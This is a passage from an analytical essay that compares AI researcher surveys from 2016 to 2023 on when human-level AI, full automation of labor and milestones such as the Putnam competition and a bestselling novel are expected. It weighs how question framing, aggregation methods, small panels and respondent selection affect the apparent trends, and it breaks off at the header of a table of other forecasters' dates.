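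The objection is weaker against a trend than against a single forecast. If the wording added the same number of years to the forecast in 2016 and in 2022, the difference between the two dates would still be correct.

The evidence suggests, however, that framing multiplies the wait rather than adding a fixed number of years to it. This matters because a calendar date combines the wait with the year of the survey, and only the wait gets multiplied. Take the waits of 45 years in 2016 and 37 in 2022 (which give 2059 rather than 2060 for the later survey), and imagine other wordings that would have halved or doubled both:

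| Effect of the imagined wording | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every wait | 22.5 years (2038.5) | 18.5 years (2040.5) | 2 years later |
| None | 45 years (2061) | 37 years (2059) | 2 years earlier |
| Doubles every wait | 90 years (2106) | 74 years (2096) | 10 years earlier |

In all three rows, the wait becomes 18% shorter and the framing effect is constant, but the date moves two years later in one row and ten years earlier in another. So even under these ideal conditions, the wording determines whether a change this small moves the date earlier or later. It is safer to compare the percentage change in the wait.

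If the FAOL wait were a constant multiple of the HLMI wait, both would change by the same percentage from one survey to the next. Both fell by about 35% from 2022 to 2023, the HLMI wait from 37 years to 24 and the FAOL wait from 142 to 93. From 2016 to 2022, however, the HLMI wait fell by 18% while the FAOL wait rose by 18%, from 120 years to 142.

Small samples could explain the conflict. Only 97 people forecast FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers under the fixed-probabilities framing, leaving out the most extreme, and found that the FAOL wait had fallen by about 38 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 62. The margin was roughly 24 years either way, even with the large 2023 sample. If the 2016 answers were about as spread out, the margin for a comparison between 2016 and 2022 would be nearer 40 years, and a 28-year change would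 be well within it.

So the later FAOL date is not good evidence that researchers became more sceptical, though someone who relied on it could easily have reached a different conclusion from the same surveys.

Some respondents are asked how likely human-level AI is by given years, and others are asked in which year its probability will reach given levels. To keep this difference in wording from distorting the trend between surveys, its effect has to stay the same size, and each survey has to give the two versions to the same proportions of respondents.

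In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts meant the last date in the fixed-years HLMI question to be 50 years away, as in the other questions, but typed 40 by mistake. It has kept 40 since then so that the surveys stay comparable. The 2019 team used 50 years for its main sample and defined the target differently, which is another reason to keep that survey out of the trend.

The same wording can still affect forecasts differently from one survey to the next, because most of the 2022 respondents were new and because expectations change. When people think HLMI is far away, the year by which they give it a 50% chance lies well beyond the last year in the question, so analysts have to extrapolate, whereas for people who think HLMI is near, that year falls between two of their answers. Among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, Zhang and colleagues found significantly later forecasts under the fixed-years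 framing (p = 0.03) but no significant change under the fixed-probabilities framing (p = 0.86). This hints that the effect can change, although the groups contained only 22 and 27 people.

A moderate change in the effect of the wording could move the headline date by several times as much as it moved between 2016 and 2022. Suppose the fixed-years answers stayed the same while the fixed-probabilities wait fell from 71% of the fixed-years wait to 57%, as the 2016 and 2019 estimates would suggest if taken at face value. The waits of half the sample would become about a fifth shorter, and the combined wait roughly a tenth shorter. With a starting wait of 45 years, the headline date would be four or five years earlier.

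The proportions are less of a worry because AI Impacts assigned the framings at random in equal numbers, and in 2023, 51% of the usable HLMI forecasts came from the fixed-probabilities group. But even a small imbalance could produce a very small change in the combined date. With 17 years between the two framings, moving six percentage points of the sample from one to the other shifts that date by about a year. Respondents expected longer waits in 2016 and 2022, so the gap was probably wider and perhaps four points would have been enough. If each person's framing was decided as if by a coin toss, an imbalance of three or four points would not be unusual among 259 or 461 people.

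Comparing only people who were given the same framing removes this problem. Grace and colleagues did that when they tested the change from 2022 to 2023, but they do not report the same test for the change from 2016 to 2022.

The one-year change is far too small to interpret. It is a seventeenth of the gap between the two framings in 2023, and about a hundredth of the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2022. Chance differences in who received which form could have produced or reversed it. Framing could also have hidden a real shift of several years in either direction.

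The framing effect is unlikely to have hidden a large fall in the forecast date between 2016 and 2022. To hide a fall of 13 years, like the one recorded in 2023, the effect would have had to change greatly between two surveys with almost identical questions, and by just enough to cancel the fall. The answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) don't point to a hidden fall either, since their date moved later. On either question, the researchers surveyed in 2022 did not put human-level AI much closer than those surveyed in 2016.

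## The 2019 survey: new respondents and the same people asked again

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues collected forecasts from two groups. The main sample consisted of newly contacted researchers, 289 of whom gave usable answers about human-level machine intelligence. The panel was 49 people who had already answered in 2016. The main sample's 50% date was 2060 and the panel's was 2076, but the two groups answered different questions.

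### New respondents and an easier target

The main sample's date was 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey under the same median-parameters method. The rest of the curve also barely moved. The 10% date went from 2032 to 2034, and the 90% date from 2106 to 2107. The probability of arrival by 2050 fell from 38% to 34%.

Zhang and colleagues used randomization tests to see whether chance could explain such a small difference. A computer measures the distance between the two surveys' curves, then pools all the respondents and splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes. It draws a curve for each new group, measures the distance again, and repeats the random split thousands of times. If it makes no difference which survey a person answered, the real distance should be typical of the distances from the random splits.

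They measured the distance between the curves in two ways. The Wasserstein metric is the area between the curves, here from 2019 to 2080. That area amounts to an average gap of about 3 percentage points, and some 60% of the shuffles produced an average gap at least as large (p = 0.597). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the widest gap between the curves in any year. It was about 4 points, and 65% of the shuffles produced a widest gap at least as large (p = 0.648).

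Chance could therefore easily have produced the two-year difference, but the test would probably also have missed a real shift of five years. By a rough calculation, a p-value of 0.6 for a two-year shift implies a standard error of nearly four years.

A bigger problem is that the question had changed. The survey gave the main sample the easier "human-level" definition, which requires AI to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and ignores cost. The team took its list of tasks from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, and fixed the standard of comparison at workers in 2019. If researchers' opinions had stayed the same, the easier target should have produced a date earlier than 2058, but the date was two years later.

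If researchers in 2016 would have expected the easier target in 2050, eight years before HLMI, then the 2060 date would mean a ten-year delay, hidden by the coincidental closeness of 2058 and 2060. Nobody asked the 2016 sample about the easier target, so we don't know how much earlier they would have expected it. The difference may be small, because people who took "every task" loosely in 2016 may have pictured something close to the later definition. The published question for the main sample also lacks the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents who allowed for one would have given later dates, which would counteract the effect of the easier target.

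AI Impacts' warning about comparing the 2019 data with its own seems right for the main sample. A randomization test estimates how much two groups of people would differ by chance, but it can't correct for asking them different questions. The warning applies much less to the panel's HLMI forecasts, which used the original definition.

### The same people after three years

Eighty-four people from the 2016 survey replied to the new invitation, and the 49 who make up the panel each had the same framing as before. Their combined forecast moved later at every point on the curve:

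| Panel forecast of HLMI | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% date | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% date | 2105 | 2134 |
| Probability by 2050 | 31% | 18% |

The forecast wait until a 50% chance of human-level AI grew from 46 years to 57, even though three years had passed. But the randomization tests showed no significant difference between the curves (p = 0.101 for the area and 0.111 for the widest gap). About one shuffle in ten produced a difference at least this large, which is more than the usual threshold of one in twenty.

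With 49 people, only a very large change would reliably pass that threshold. A p-value of 0.10 corresponds to an estimate about 1.6 times its standard error, so a 14-year shift implies a standard error of eight or nine years. On that basis:

- An observed shift would have to be about 17 years to count as significant.
- If the true shift were 13 years, the size of the fall recorded in 2023, a panel like this would detect it only about one time in three.
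- For an 80% chance of detection, the true shift would have to be about 24 years.

(These figures are approximate, because the tests compare whole curves and not just the 50% dates.)

So the lack of significance is poor evidence that the panel's views stayed the same. But these researchers probably hadn't come to expect HLMI much sooner, because the same rough calculation gives a 95% range for the change from about 3 years earlier to 31 years later.

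The 14-year figure itself is fragile, because the two framings give different pictures. These are the panel's median answers:

| Framing | Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 17, 47, 97 | 20, 40, 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 2%, 10%, 22% | 1%, 4%, 10% |

Among the 27 people who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the date from 2063 to 2059. The 22 who gave probabilities became more sceptical. Their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half, even though the 40 years now ended three years later, which should have raised it slightly. This is the only significant change in the panel's HLMI forecasts (p = 0.026), but correcting for testing two framings would raise the p-value to 0.051.

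The move to 2076 therefore seems to come mostly from people who never named a 50% date. The gamma curve fitted to their median answers reaches 50% after roughly 85 years for 2016 and more than 150 for 2019. A fall of 12 percentage points in the last answer, along with smaller falls in the other two, added about 70 years to the extrapolated date. These people probably became more doubtful about the next 40 years, but we can infer very little from their answers about whether they would now name 2076 or a very different year.

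Only 14% of the people who replied again had taken their first degree in Asia, against 29% of those who didn't. In both surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. That may be why the panel's 2016 date was four years later than the full sample's. This difference in background can't explain the change after 2016, since the same people answered both times.

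A larger panel would give stronger evidence. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey and asked them the same questions as before. Its page on the 2022 survey describes this design but reports no results from it.

### Task milestones that moved earlier

Respondents in 2019 also forecast narrower milestones. Each person received three, for an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone. The 2016 survey had asked about 18 of the same milestones, and Zhang and colleagues report that the main 2019 sample gave earlier dates for 13 of them. The largest change was 29 years, for matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The forecast for writing a *New York Times* bestselling novel moved 25 years earlier, and the forecast for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals moved 12 years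 earlier.

These moves are more surprising because the 2019 question was harder to satisfy. In 2016 a milestone counted once it was "feasible", meaning one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2019 it counted only once someone had "achieved and made public" the result, so if a lab could produce a bestselling novel but never did, the milestone would remain unmet. The team adopted this standard because outsiders can check it.

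Zhang and colleagues argue that an earlier date in 2019 makes it certain that beliefs had changed, because nothing can be achieved before it is feasible. They say a later date might only reflect the expected delay between feasibility and achievement. But "certain" is too strong, because the argument assumes that respondents answer consistently, and the late dates for full automation of labor show that researchers don't always do so.

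The fixed-years questions also changed, from asking about 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 to asking about 1, 5 and 10 in 2019, so ten years went from the shortest period to the longest. If people tend to give low probabilities for the first period and high ones for the last, whatever the periods are, this change alone would make milestones look closer. It may explain some of the rise in the median probabilities for what AI would do within ten years, which went from 1% to 20% for writing a bestselling novel and from 5% to 50% for succeeding in the Putnam competition.

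The change can't all be due to the list, because the fixed-probabilities framing used the same probabilities in both years and its results also changed a lot. Under that framing, the median number of years until a 50% chance fell from 30 to 15 for the novel, from 35 to 12.5 for the Putnam competition, and from 50 to 20 for the theorems.

How much earlier the forecast date for the novel became between the 2016 and 2019 surveys depends on how the forecasts are aggregated. With the median-parameters method, used in the paper's main text, the date moved about 25 years, from 2059 to 2034. With the mean-probabilities method, reported in the supplement, it moved about 15 years, from mid-2049 to late 2034.

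For some other milestones, the choice of method reverses the direction:

| Milestone | Median-parameters method, 2016 → 2019 | Mean-probabilities method, 2016 → 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2059.9 → 2030.6 | 2050.3 → 2031.8 |
| Bestselling novel | 2058.8 → 2034.1 | 2049.5 → 2034.8 |
| Publishable theorems | 2056.0 → 2044.1 | 2059.8 → 2041.8 |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 2035.3 → 2028.4 | 2024.8 → 2026.8 |
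| Simple Python programs | 2031.4 → 2028.3 | 2024.7 → 2027.6 |
| Translation at the level of a fluent amateur | 2024.4 → 2025.5 | 2024.4 → 2025.8 |

Of the 18 milestones in the supplement, 13 moved earlier under the median-parameters method but only 7 did under the mean-probabilities method. The count of 13 is therefore not robust, although most of the changes under the second method are small and the harder question could account for many of the delays.

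The LEGO milestone shows why the methods disagree. In 2016 the median answer under the fixed-probabilities framing was 10 years for a 50% chance, and under the fixed-years framing it was a 58% chance within 10 years. Both put the 50% date at about 2026 or a little before. The median-parameters method gives 2035 because, in this case, combining the median shape with the median scale produces a curve that doesn't resemble a typical answer. This distortion is smaller for the 2019 answers, so part of LEGO's apparent seven-year move is an artefact of the method.

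The forecasts for the Putnam competition, the novel and the theorems moved by more than a decade under either method. These were the three milestones that the 2016 respondents had placed furthest away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecast for the novel moved because of recent progress in language processing with transformers, the type of neural network behind Google's BERT model of 2018 and later GPT-3.

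The significance tests had mixed results. Measured by the area between curves, three milestones differed significantly between the surveys: sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups (p = 0.0002), beating professional game testers at all Atari games (p = 0.001) and the Putnam competition (p = 0.012). The difference for writing a novel narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). All these tests used median-parameters curves, which is a particular problem for the first two milestones. Their dates from the 2016 survey were 2035 and 2034 by that method, but 2024 and 2025 by the other. The Putnam result looks more reliable. Zhang and colleagues write that none of the three differences was significant when they measured the widest gap between the curves instead, but their table gives p = 0.010 for the Putnam competition on that test.

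They also tested the 18 milestones jointly by combining their p-values in three ways. With the area measure, two of the combinations were clearly significant (p = 0.003 for both) and one was not (p = 0.066). With the widest-gap measure, none was close to significant.

The panel's milestone forecasts didn't move earlier either. Among the 41 people with usable milestone forecasts, the 2016 and 2019 answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), and those given the fixed-probabilities framing forecast slightly longer waits in 2019 (p = 0.04). The panel data can't be used to check the most striking changes, because only two members had forecast the Putnam competition and only one had forecast the novel. That person changed the date for the novel from 2066 to 2086.

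By the start of 2022, AI systems had reached two of the 2016 milestones. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 respondents' 50% date. Agent57, from the AI company DeepMind, reached the Atari milestone in March 2020. Only five or six months before that announcement, the 2019 respondents had put the milestone at 2024.

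Both came early, but the 2016 forecasts as a whole implied that about four milestones would have happened by then, with a 95% range from one to seven. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one happened. By this count, the researchers had not been too cautious about the near future. But the count may be too low. Zhang and colleagues knew of no one who had tested recent models against the survey's descriptions, and they note that language models might already have been able to write a high-scoring history essay, for example.

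### No link between milestone dates and HLMI dates

If researchers saw the milestones as steps toward human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), those who expected the milestones soon would tend to expect HLMI soon too. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people in the main sample. They used the number of years each person forecast until a 50% chance of HLMI to predict the number of years that person forecast until each milestone, taking logarithms of both and adjusting for some milestones being harder than others.

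They found no significant relationship. The coefficient was 0.067 (p = 0.695) in one version of the model and 0.045 (p = 0.785) in another. If the two waits rose in proportion, it would be 1. A coefficient of 0.067 means that someone who expects to wait twice as long for human-level machine intelligence expects to wait only about 5% longer for a given milestone (2^0.067 ≈ 1.05).

The standard error is 0.165, so the 95% range runs from about −0.26 to 0.39. That range excludes a proportional link but not a modest one. Noise also biases the estimate toward zero, and the HLMI dates are very noisy, partly because about half of them come from the fixed-years framing and many of those are extrapolations.

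The test compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show what happens when a person changes their mind about a milestone. But it does make the 2019 results less puzzling. Researchers' answers about the bestselling novel had little to do with their answers about human-level machine intelligence, so they could move their forecasts for the novel 15 or 25 years earlier without moving their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence.

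## The 2022 survey: what moved and what did not after GPT-3

The researchers who answered AI Impacts in the summer of 2022 had had two years to see what GPT-3 could do.

AI Impacts calculated the respondents' combined wait of about 37 years for HLMI from two quite different sets of answers. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), a repost of Grace's announcement, gives a wait of 29 years for people asked to name a number of years and 46 for people asked to give probabilities. The 17-year gap is as wide as the one in 2023, although both waits were longer in 2022.

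### Eight years shorter or one year earlier

AI Impacts described the change since 2016 as an eight-year drop in the wait, but when it announced the next survey, it wrote that the forecast "had only shifted about a year". Both descriptions rest on the same answers, apart from small changes to the code and data cleaning that had moved the 2022 survey's forecast from 2059 to 2060, as Grace and colleagues explain in the preprint of their 2025 paper.

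The descriptions differ in what counts as no change. Suppose a builder says in 2016 that a bridge will open in 2061. If work stays on schedule, the builder should still say 2061 in 2022, with six fewer years to wait. Comparing dates suits a forecast like that. Now suppose someone in 2016 thinks a discovery has the same chance of happening every year, with even odds within 45 years. After six years without the discovery, that person should still give it even odds within the next 45 years. The date then slips to 2067 while the wait stays the same, so it makes more sense to compare waits.

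Researchers' forecasts of HLMI fall somewhere between the two. They gave it some chance of arriving almost immediately, and it had not arrived by 2022.

### Where the date would have stood with no news

A no-news baseline shows where the 2016 forecast should have stood in 2022 if researchers had learned nothing in six years except that HLMI had not arrived. If F(t) is the probability in 2016 of arrival within t years, the probability of arrival by then, given that the first six years brought nothing, is:

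[F(t) − F(6)] / [1 − F(6)]

Setting this to 50% and rearranging gives:

F(t) = 50% + F(6)/2

So the new 50% date is the point where the old curve reaches 50% plus half of the probability that has been used up.

Grace and colleagues published two points on the 2016 aggregate curve, a 10% chance of human-level AI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.23 and a scale of 49 years passes through both, and it gives a 6.3% chance of arrival within six years. Since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, the new median is where the curve reaches about 53.2%, 48.6 years after 2016. Six years without arrival should therefore have pushed the median back by three or four years, to 2064 or 2065.

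| What counts as no change | Unchanged forecast in 2022 | Move to the published 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| The wait stays at 45 years | 2067 | 7 years earlier |
| The 2016 curve with six uneventful years removed | 2064–2065 | 4–5 years earlier |
| The date stays at 2061 | 2061 | 1 year earlier |

Using the original date of 2059 makes each of these changes one year larger, so the change in the first row is eight years rather than seven, matching AI Impacts' figure.

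By the middle measure, researchers in 2022 were somewhat more optimistic about the speed of progress than those in 2016, but the same calculation gives a different result for the early part of the curve. In the 2016 survey, the 10% date was 2025. If researchers had learned nothing since then, it should have slipped to 2029 or 2030, and Grace and colleagues report 2029 for the 2022 survey. So two years after GPT-3, researchers thought HLMI was about as likely to arrive in the 2020s as the 2016 forecasts would have implied without any new information.

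The baseline is only an illustration. The real aggregate is an average of several hundred curves, and a single gamma curve through two of its points may be too steep or too shallow around 2061. If the real curve is flatter there, the date has to move even later to make up the missing 3%.

Treating the aggregate as one person's belief also tends to make the baseline too late. The three imaginary respondents had 50% points 20, 50 and 100 years away, and each thinks HLMI has a constant chance of arriving every year. After six years without HLMI, each would give the same wait as before, so their combined date would be six years later. Applying the formula to their combined curve makes it eight years later, because the formula gives less weight to the person who expected HLMI soonest, while a survey still counts that person as one respondent in three. A fairer baseline for the real survey might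 therefore be somewhat earlier than 2064, which would make the move to 2060 smaller.

Chance could also explain a change of this size. When Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023, the margin of error was about five years either way. The 2016 sample was much smaller than the 2023 one. If its answers were about as spread out as those from 2023, the margin for comparing 2016 with 2022 would be roughly seven years.

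The forecast probably moved a little earlier than the passage of time alone would have put it, though it may have stayed where it was. A shift of 13 years looks unlikely on these figures.

### Milestones due soon and milestones far away

Forecasts for narrower milestones, by contrast, seem at first to have moved later. Grace and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that "out of the 18 tasks asked in 2016", 3 predictions moved earlier and 15 moved later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had found 13 of 18 moving earlier. Taken at face value, these results suggest that researchers became more optimistic about particular tasks by 2019, then less optimistic after GPT-3.

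But the two sets of 18 tasks differ. The 2016 survey asked about 32 tasks, and Grace and colleagues showed 18 of them in the main chart of their 2018 paper, so those are probably the ones they counted later. Unlike that chart, the 2019 list included writing simple Python programs and left out winning at poker.

The 18 tasks in the chart fall into three groups by how far away the 2016 respondents placed them:

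| 50% wait in 2016 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 years | Angry Birds, the World Series of Poker, folding laundry, StarCraft II |
| 8 to 12 years | Transcribing speech, translating like a fluent amateur, telephone banking, assembling LEGO, all Atari games, reading text aloud, a high-school history essay, explaining its own moves in games, a Top 40 song, a 5 km race on two legs |
| 18 to 43 years | Go with only as much practice as a human, a bestselling novel, the Putnam competition, publishable theorems |

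The dates forecast in 2016 for the four tasks in the first row had all passed by the summer of 2022. Respondents in 2022 gave their forecasts as a number of years from then, so their dates for these tasks were almost bound to be later. AI Impacts kept every 2016 task in its later surveys, even those it thought a machine had already done. A respondent who knew that a program had beaten top poker players in 2019 still could not give a date in the past.

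The same problem affects the ten tasks in the second row, but less severely. In 2016, respondents expected amateur-level translation in about eight years, or 2024. Suppose that by 2022 someone thought machines still couldn't do it and had learned nothing else. If the chance of success was the same every year, their forecast should have moved to 2030. If the chance rose over time (a gamma curve with a shape of 2), it should have moved to about 2027. So for most of these tasks, an unchanged opinion would produce a later date, although a later date is an odd answer for any task that machines had already mastered.

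#### Which later survey the count refers to

Grace and colleagues don't say whether they compared the 2016 dates with those from 2022 or 2023. Their comparison follows a remark about both surveys. The published figures weakly suggest that they used the 2022 dates.

Three tasks had earlier dates in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey: theorem-proving moved from 2059 to 2045, the bestselling novel from 2049 to about 2030 (as dated by AI Impacts), and the Putnam competition from 2050 to within ten years of the 2023 survey. Respondents in 2023 also expected Go within ten years, which means 2033 or sooner, while the 2016 date was late 2033. That would make at least four tasks with earlier dates, one more than Grace and colleagues counted. Including Go depends on a difference of less than a year, so a small recalculation of the 2016 answers could remove it.

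The forecast dates for the novel, the Putnam competition and the theorems had almost certainly moved earlier by 2022, whichever survey Grace and colleagues used. They estimated how much the forecast wait for each task fell between 2022 and 2023 among respondents asked to answer in years. Even adding the upper end of the 95% range for each fall to the 2023 wait gives 2022 forecasts of about 2039 for the novel, 2043 for the Putnam competition and 2051 for the theorems, all well before the 2016 dates.

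Forecasts for these three tasks had also moved earlier by more than a decade in 2019, so both surveys show the largest changes. The results conflict mostly on tasks that were only a few years away, and much of the conflict comes from the choice of method. With the mean-probabilities method, which AI Impacts used, 7 tasks have earlier dates in 2019 instead of 13. The drop from 7 to 3 could reflect the different task list and the three years between surveys, without any change in researchers' views.

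The counts also leave out the size of each change, so a task whose date slipped by six months counts as much as the novel-writing task, whose date moved by ten years or more. That makes 15 against 3 a poor measure of how opinion moved overall, and Grace and colleagues give no average change in the task dates between 2016 and 2022.

### Truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers

Forecasts for occupations followed a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast dates for three of the four named jobs (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon) were later in "2022/2023" than in 2016, while the date for AI researcher was earlier.

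The paper combines the two later surveys here too, but this doesn't matter for three of the jobs. All four dates were earlier in 2023 than in 2022, so if the date for surgeons was still later in 2023 than in 2016, it must have been even later in 2022. The same argument fails for AI researchers, whose date was earlier in 2023 than in 2016. According to AI Impacts, that date moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so it may not have been earlier in 2022 than in 2016. The paper's wording suggests that it was, but the published numbers don't confirm it.

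In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. The passage of time alone would have pushed the first two dates back by several years. AI researcher was by far the most distant of the four jobs. The combined 2016 forecasts for it ranged from 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe to 124 years among those who had studied in North America.

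Dates that had been close in 2016 generally moved later, including the 10% date for HLMI, while most of the distant ones came nearer. The main exception is full automation of labor, the most distant of all, which moved 28 years further away. Researchers would have given answers much like these if they had become slightly more optimistic about the long run but had also seen several early deadlines pass.

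### Most researchers saw progress speeding up, but fewer than in 2016

AI Impacts also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. If researchers had seen GPT-3 as a break with the past, more of them should have chosen the second half in 2022 than in 2016.

The share of respondents who said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, while the share who said the first half had been faster rose from 10% to 18%. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years in 2016 and five in 2023, so for a typical 2022 respondent the second half probably began around 2019 or 2020 and included the whole period since GPT-3.

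Most respondents still said progress was accelerating. The question compares two periods, so someone who had seen very fast progress in both could fairly answer that they were about equal. Respondents who entered the field in 2012, at the start of the deep learning boom, were also comparing quite different years from those who entered in 2017. But these answers show no sign of a widespread feeling that the pace had picked up since 2020.

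Views about what would follow HLMI hardly changed either. Respondents in both surveys gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI. The chance they gave of this happening within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%, the only one of these figures to change.

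### Opinions about safety did change

Between 2016 and 2022, the survey recorded large changes in what researchers thought about the risks of AI. This suggests that the forecast's stability was not simply due to surveys like this being too imprecise to detect a change of opinion.

AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it did at the time. The term meant research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems.

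| Society should prioritize safety research | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

The share who wanted more or much more rose from 49% to 69% (68% in the 2025 paper). The whole increase came from "much more" answers. With 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, the 95% range for the change is about 11 to 29 percentage points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. If safety research received more attention in 2022 than in 2016, as seems likely, then "more" also meant a higher level of support in the later survey.

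Respondents also read a short argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that a system told to pursue a goal will often push everything the goal leaves out to extreme values, and that some of those things may matter to us. The share who called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022. The share who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI rose from 8% to 27%, and the share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%.

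Expectations about the effects of HLMI became gloomier. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)":

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
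| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, but this overstates the change, since the mean fell by only three points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can halve when a modest share of respondents change their answers. For an extremely bad outcome, the median understates the change. It stayed at 5% while the mean rose by half, so most of the increase must have come from people who were already above the median or had moved well above it.

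Zhang and colleagues summarized these answers as a single score, in which "extremely good" counts as 2, neutral as 0 and "extremely bad" as −2. They got 0.52 for the 2016 survey and 0.59 for their own in 2019. Applying the same scale to the 2022 means gives:

(2 × 0.24) + 0.26 − 0.17 − (2 × 0.14) = 0.29

So the fall seems to have come after 2019. The 2019 main sample was asked about the easier "human-level" definition, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the score between that group and respondents given the original definition.

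Some of these changes could reflect who chose to reply. Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, commented on the announcement that the survey displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fairly prominently. MIRI is known for its warnings about advanced AI, and its logo might have attracted people who shared its concerns. Stein-Perlman answered that AI Impacts had no data on this and that he couldn't think of a good way to measure it.

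If people who worry about advanced AI were more likely to reply in 2022 than in 2016, part of the rise in concern would be an artefact of who replied. The same bias would probably have pulled the HLMI date earlier, since these people often expect it soon. The small move to 2060 would then be even weaker evidence that researchers as a whole had changed their minds about timing.

The opinions about safety show that the researchers surveyed in 2022 were willing to give different answers from their predecessors. They don't show when those researchers expected human-level AI, since someone can worry more about a technology without expecting it any sooner.

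### The panel that could have settled it

The panel of earlier respondents that AI Impacts questioned again in 2022 could have separated changes of opinion from changes in who replied.

AI Impacts gave no findings from this panel on its results page, and the 2025 paper gives none either. AI Impacts released an anonymized dataset for the 2022 survey, but its published comparisons with 2016 all use the full samples.

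The panel could have been larger than the one in 2019, which got 49 usable HLMI forecasts from 352 invitations. The two earlier surveys had about 880 respondents between them, so the same success rate would have produced roughly 120 forecasts. People from the 2019 main sample would have been answering about the "human-level" definition, but that wouldn't affect a comparison of each person's answer with their earlier one.

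Surveying the same panel again in 2022 would also have given the first look at how individual researchers responded to GPT-3. In 2019, the panel had put HLMI 14 years later than it did in 2016, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the same people had moved back toward their original dates by 2022, the full samples could show almost no change over six years even though many people in them had changed their minds twice.

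## How other forecasters moved in the same years

Between 2020 and 2022, several forecasters outside the surveys moved their dates for advanced AI earlier by ten years or more. They include the users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions; Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022.

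### The dates that moved

Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020, four months before GPT-3. To count as "weakly general", a single system must be able to pass a list of tests, such as solving the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and exploring every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the community forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 in about the spring of 2022. Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the forecast as of 31 October 2022 as 2028.

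The Metaculus date rose as well as fell. People watching what seems to be the same chart noted 2032 in November 2020, 2047 in October 2021 and 2036 in the spring of 2022. If GPT-3 caused the early drop, most of the effect had worn off within a year and a half. The lasting fall came in the spring of 2022, when several breakthroughs arrived faster than many had expected. The Metaculus timelines shortened by about a decade at that point, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023). Comparing only November 2020 with October 2022 would show a move of four years.

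Metaculus also has a more demanding question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a system must have robotic skills and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judge tries to expose it as a machine. The forecast was mid-2057 around spring 2022, according to The Decoder, and 2040 on 31 October, according to Hadshar. Metaculus opened the question on 23 August 2020, three months after GPT-3, so it has no forecasts from before then.

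Cotra estimated when to expect transformative AI, meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computing power that training such a system might take, which she estimated partly from the human brain, with what developers would be able to afford. When she shared her report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still very much in flux. Between 2020 and 2022, the date by which she gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%.

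Kokotajlo's dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His forecast moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, 2029 in early 2022 and 2027 in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Almost all of the change came in 2020. But the 2050 figure is inferred from the 40% chance he gave HLMI by 2040, and the 2030 figure is his date for a "point of no return", which could come before human-level AI.

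| Forecast | Earlier date | Date in 2022 | Change in the date | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
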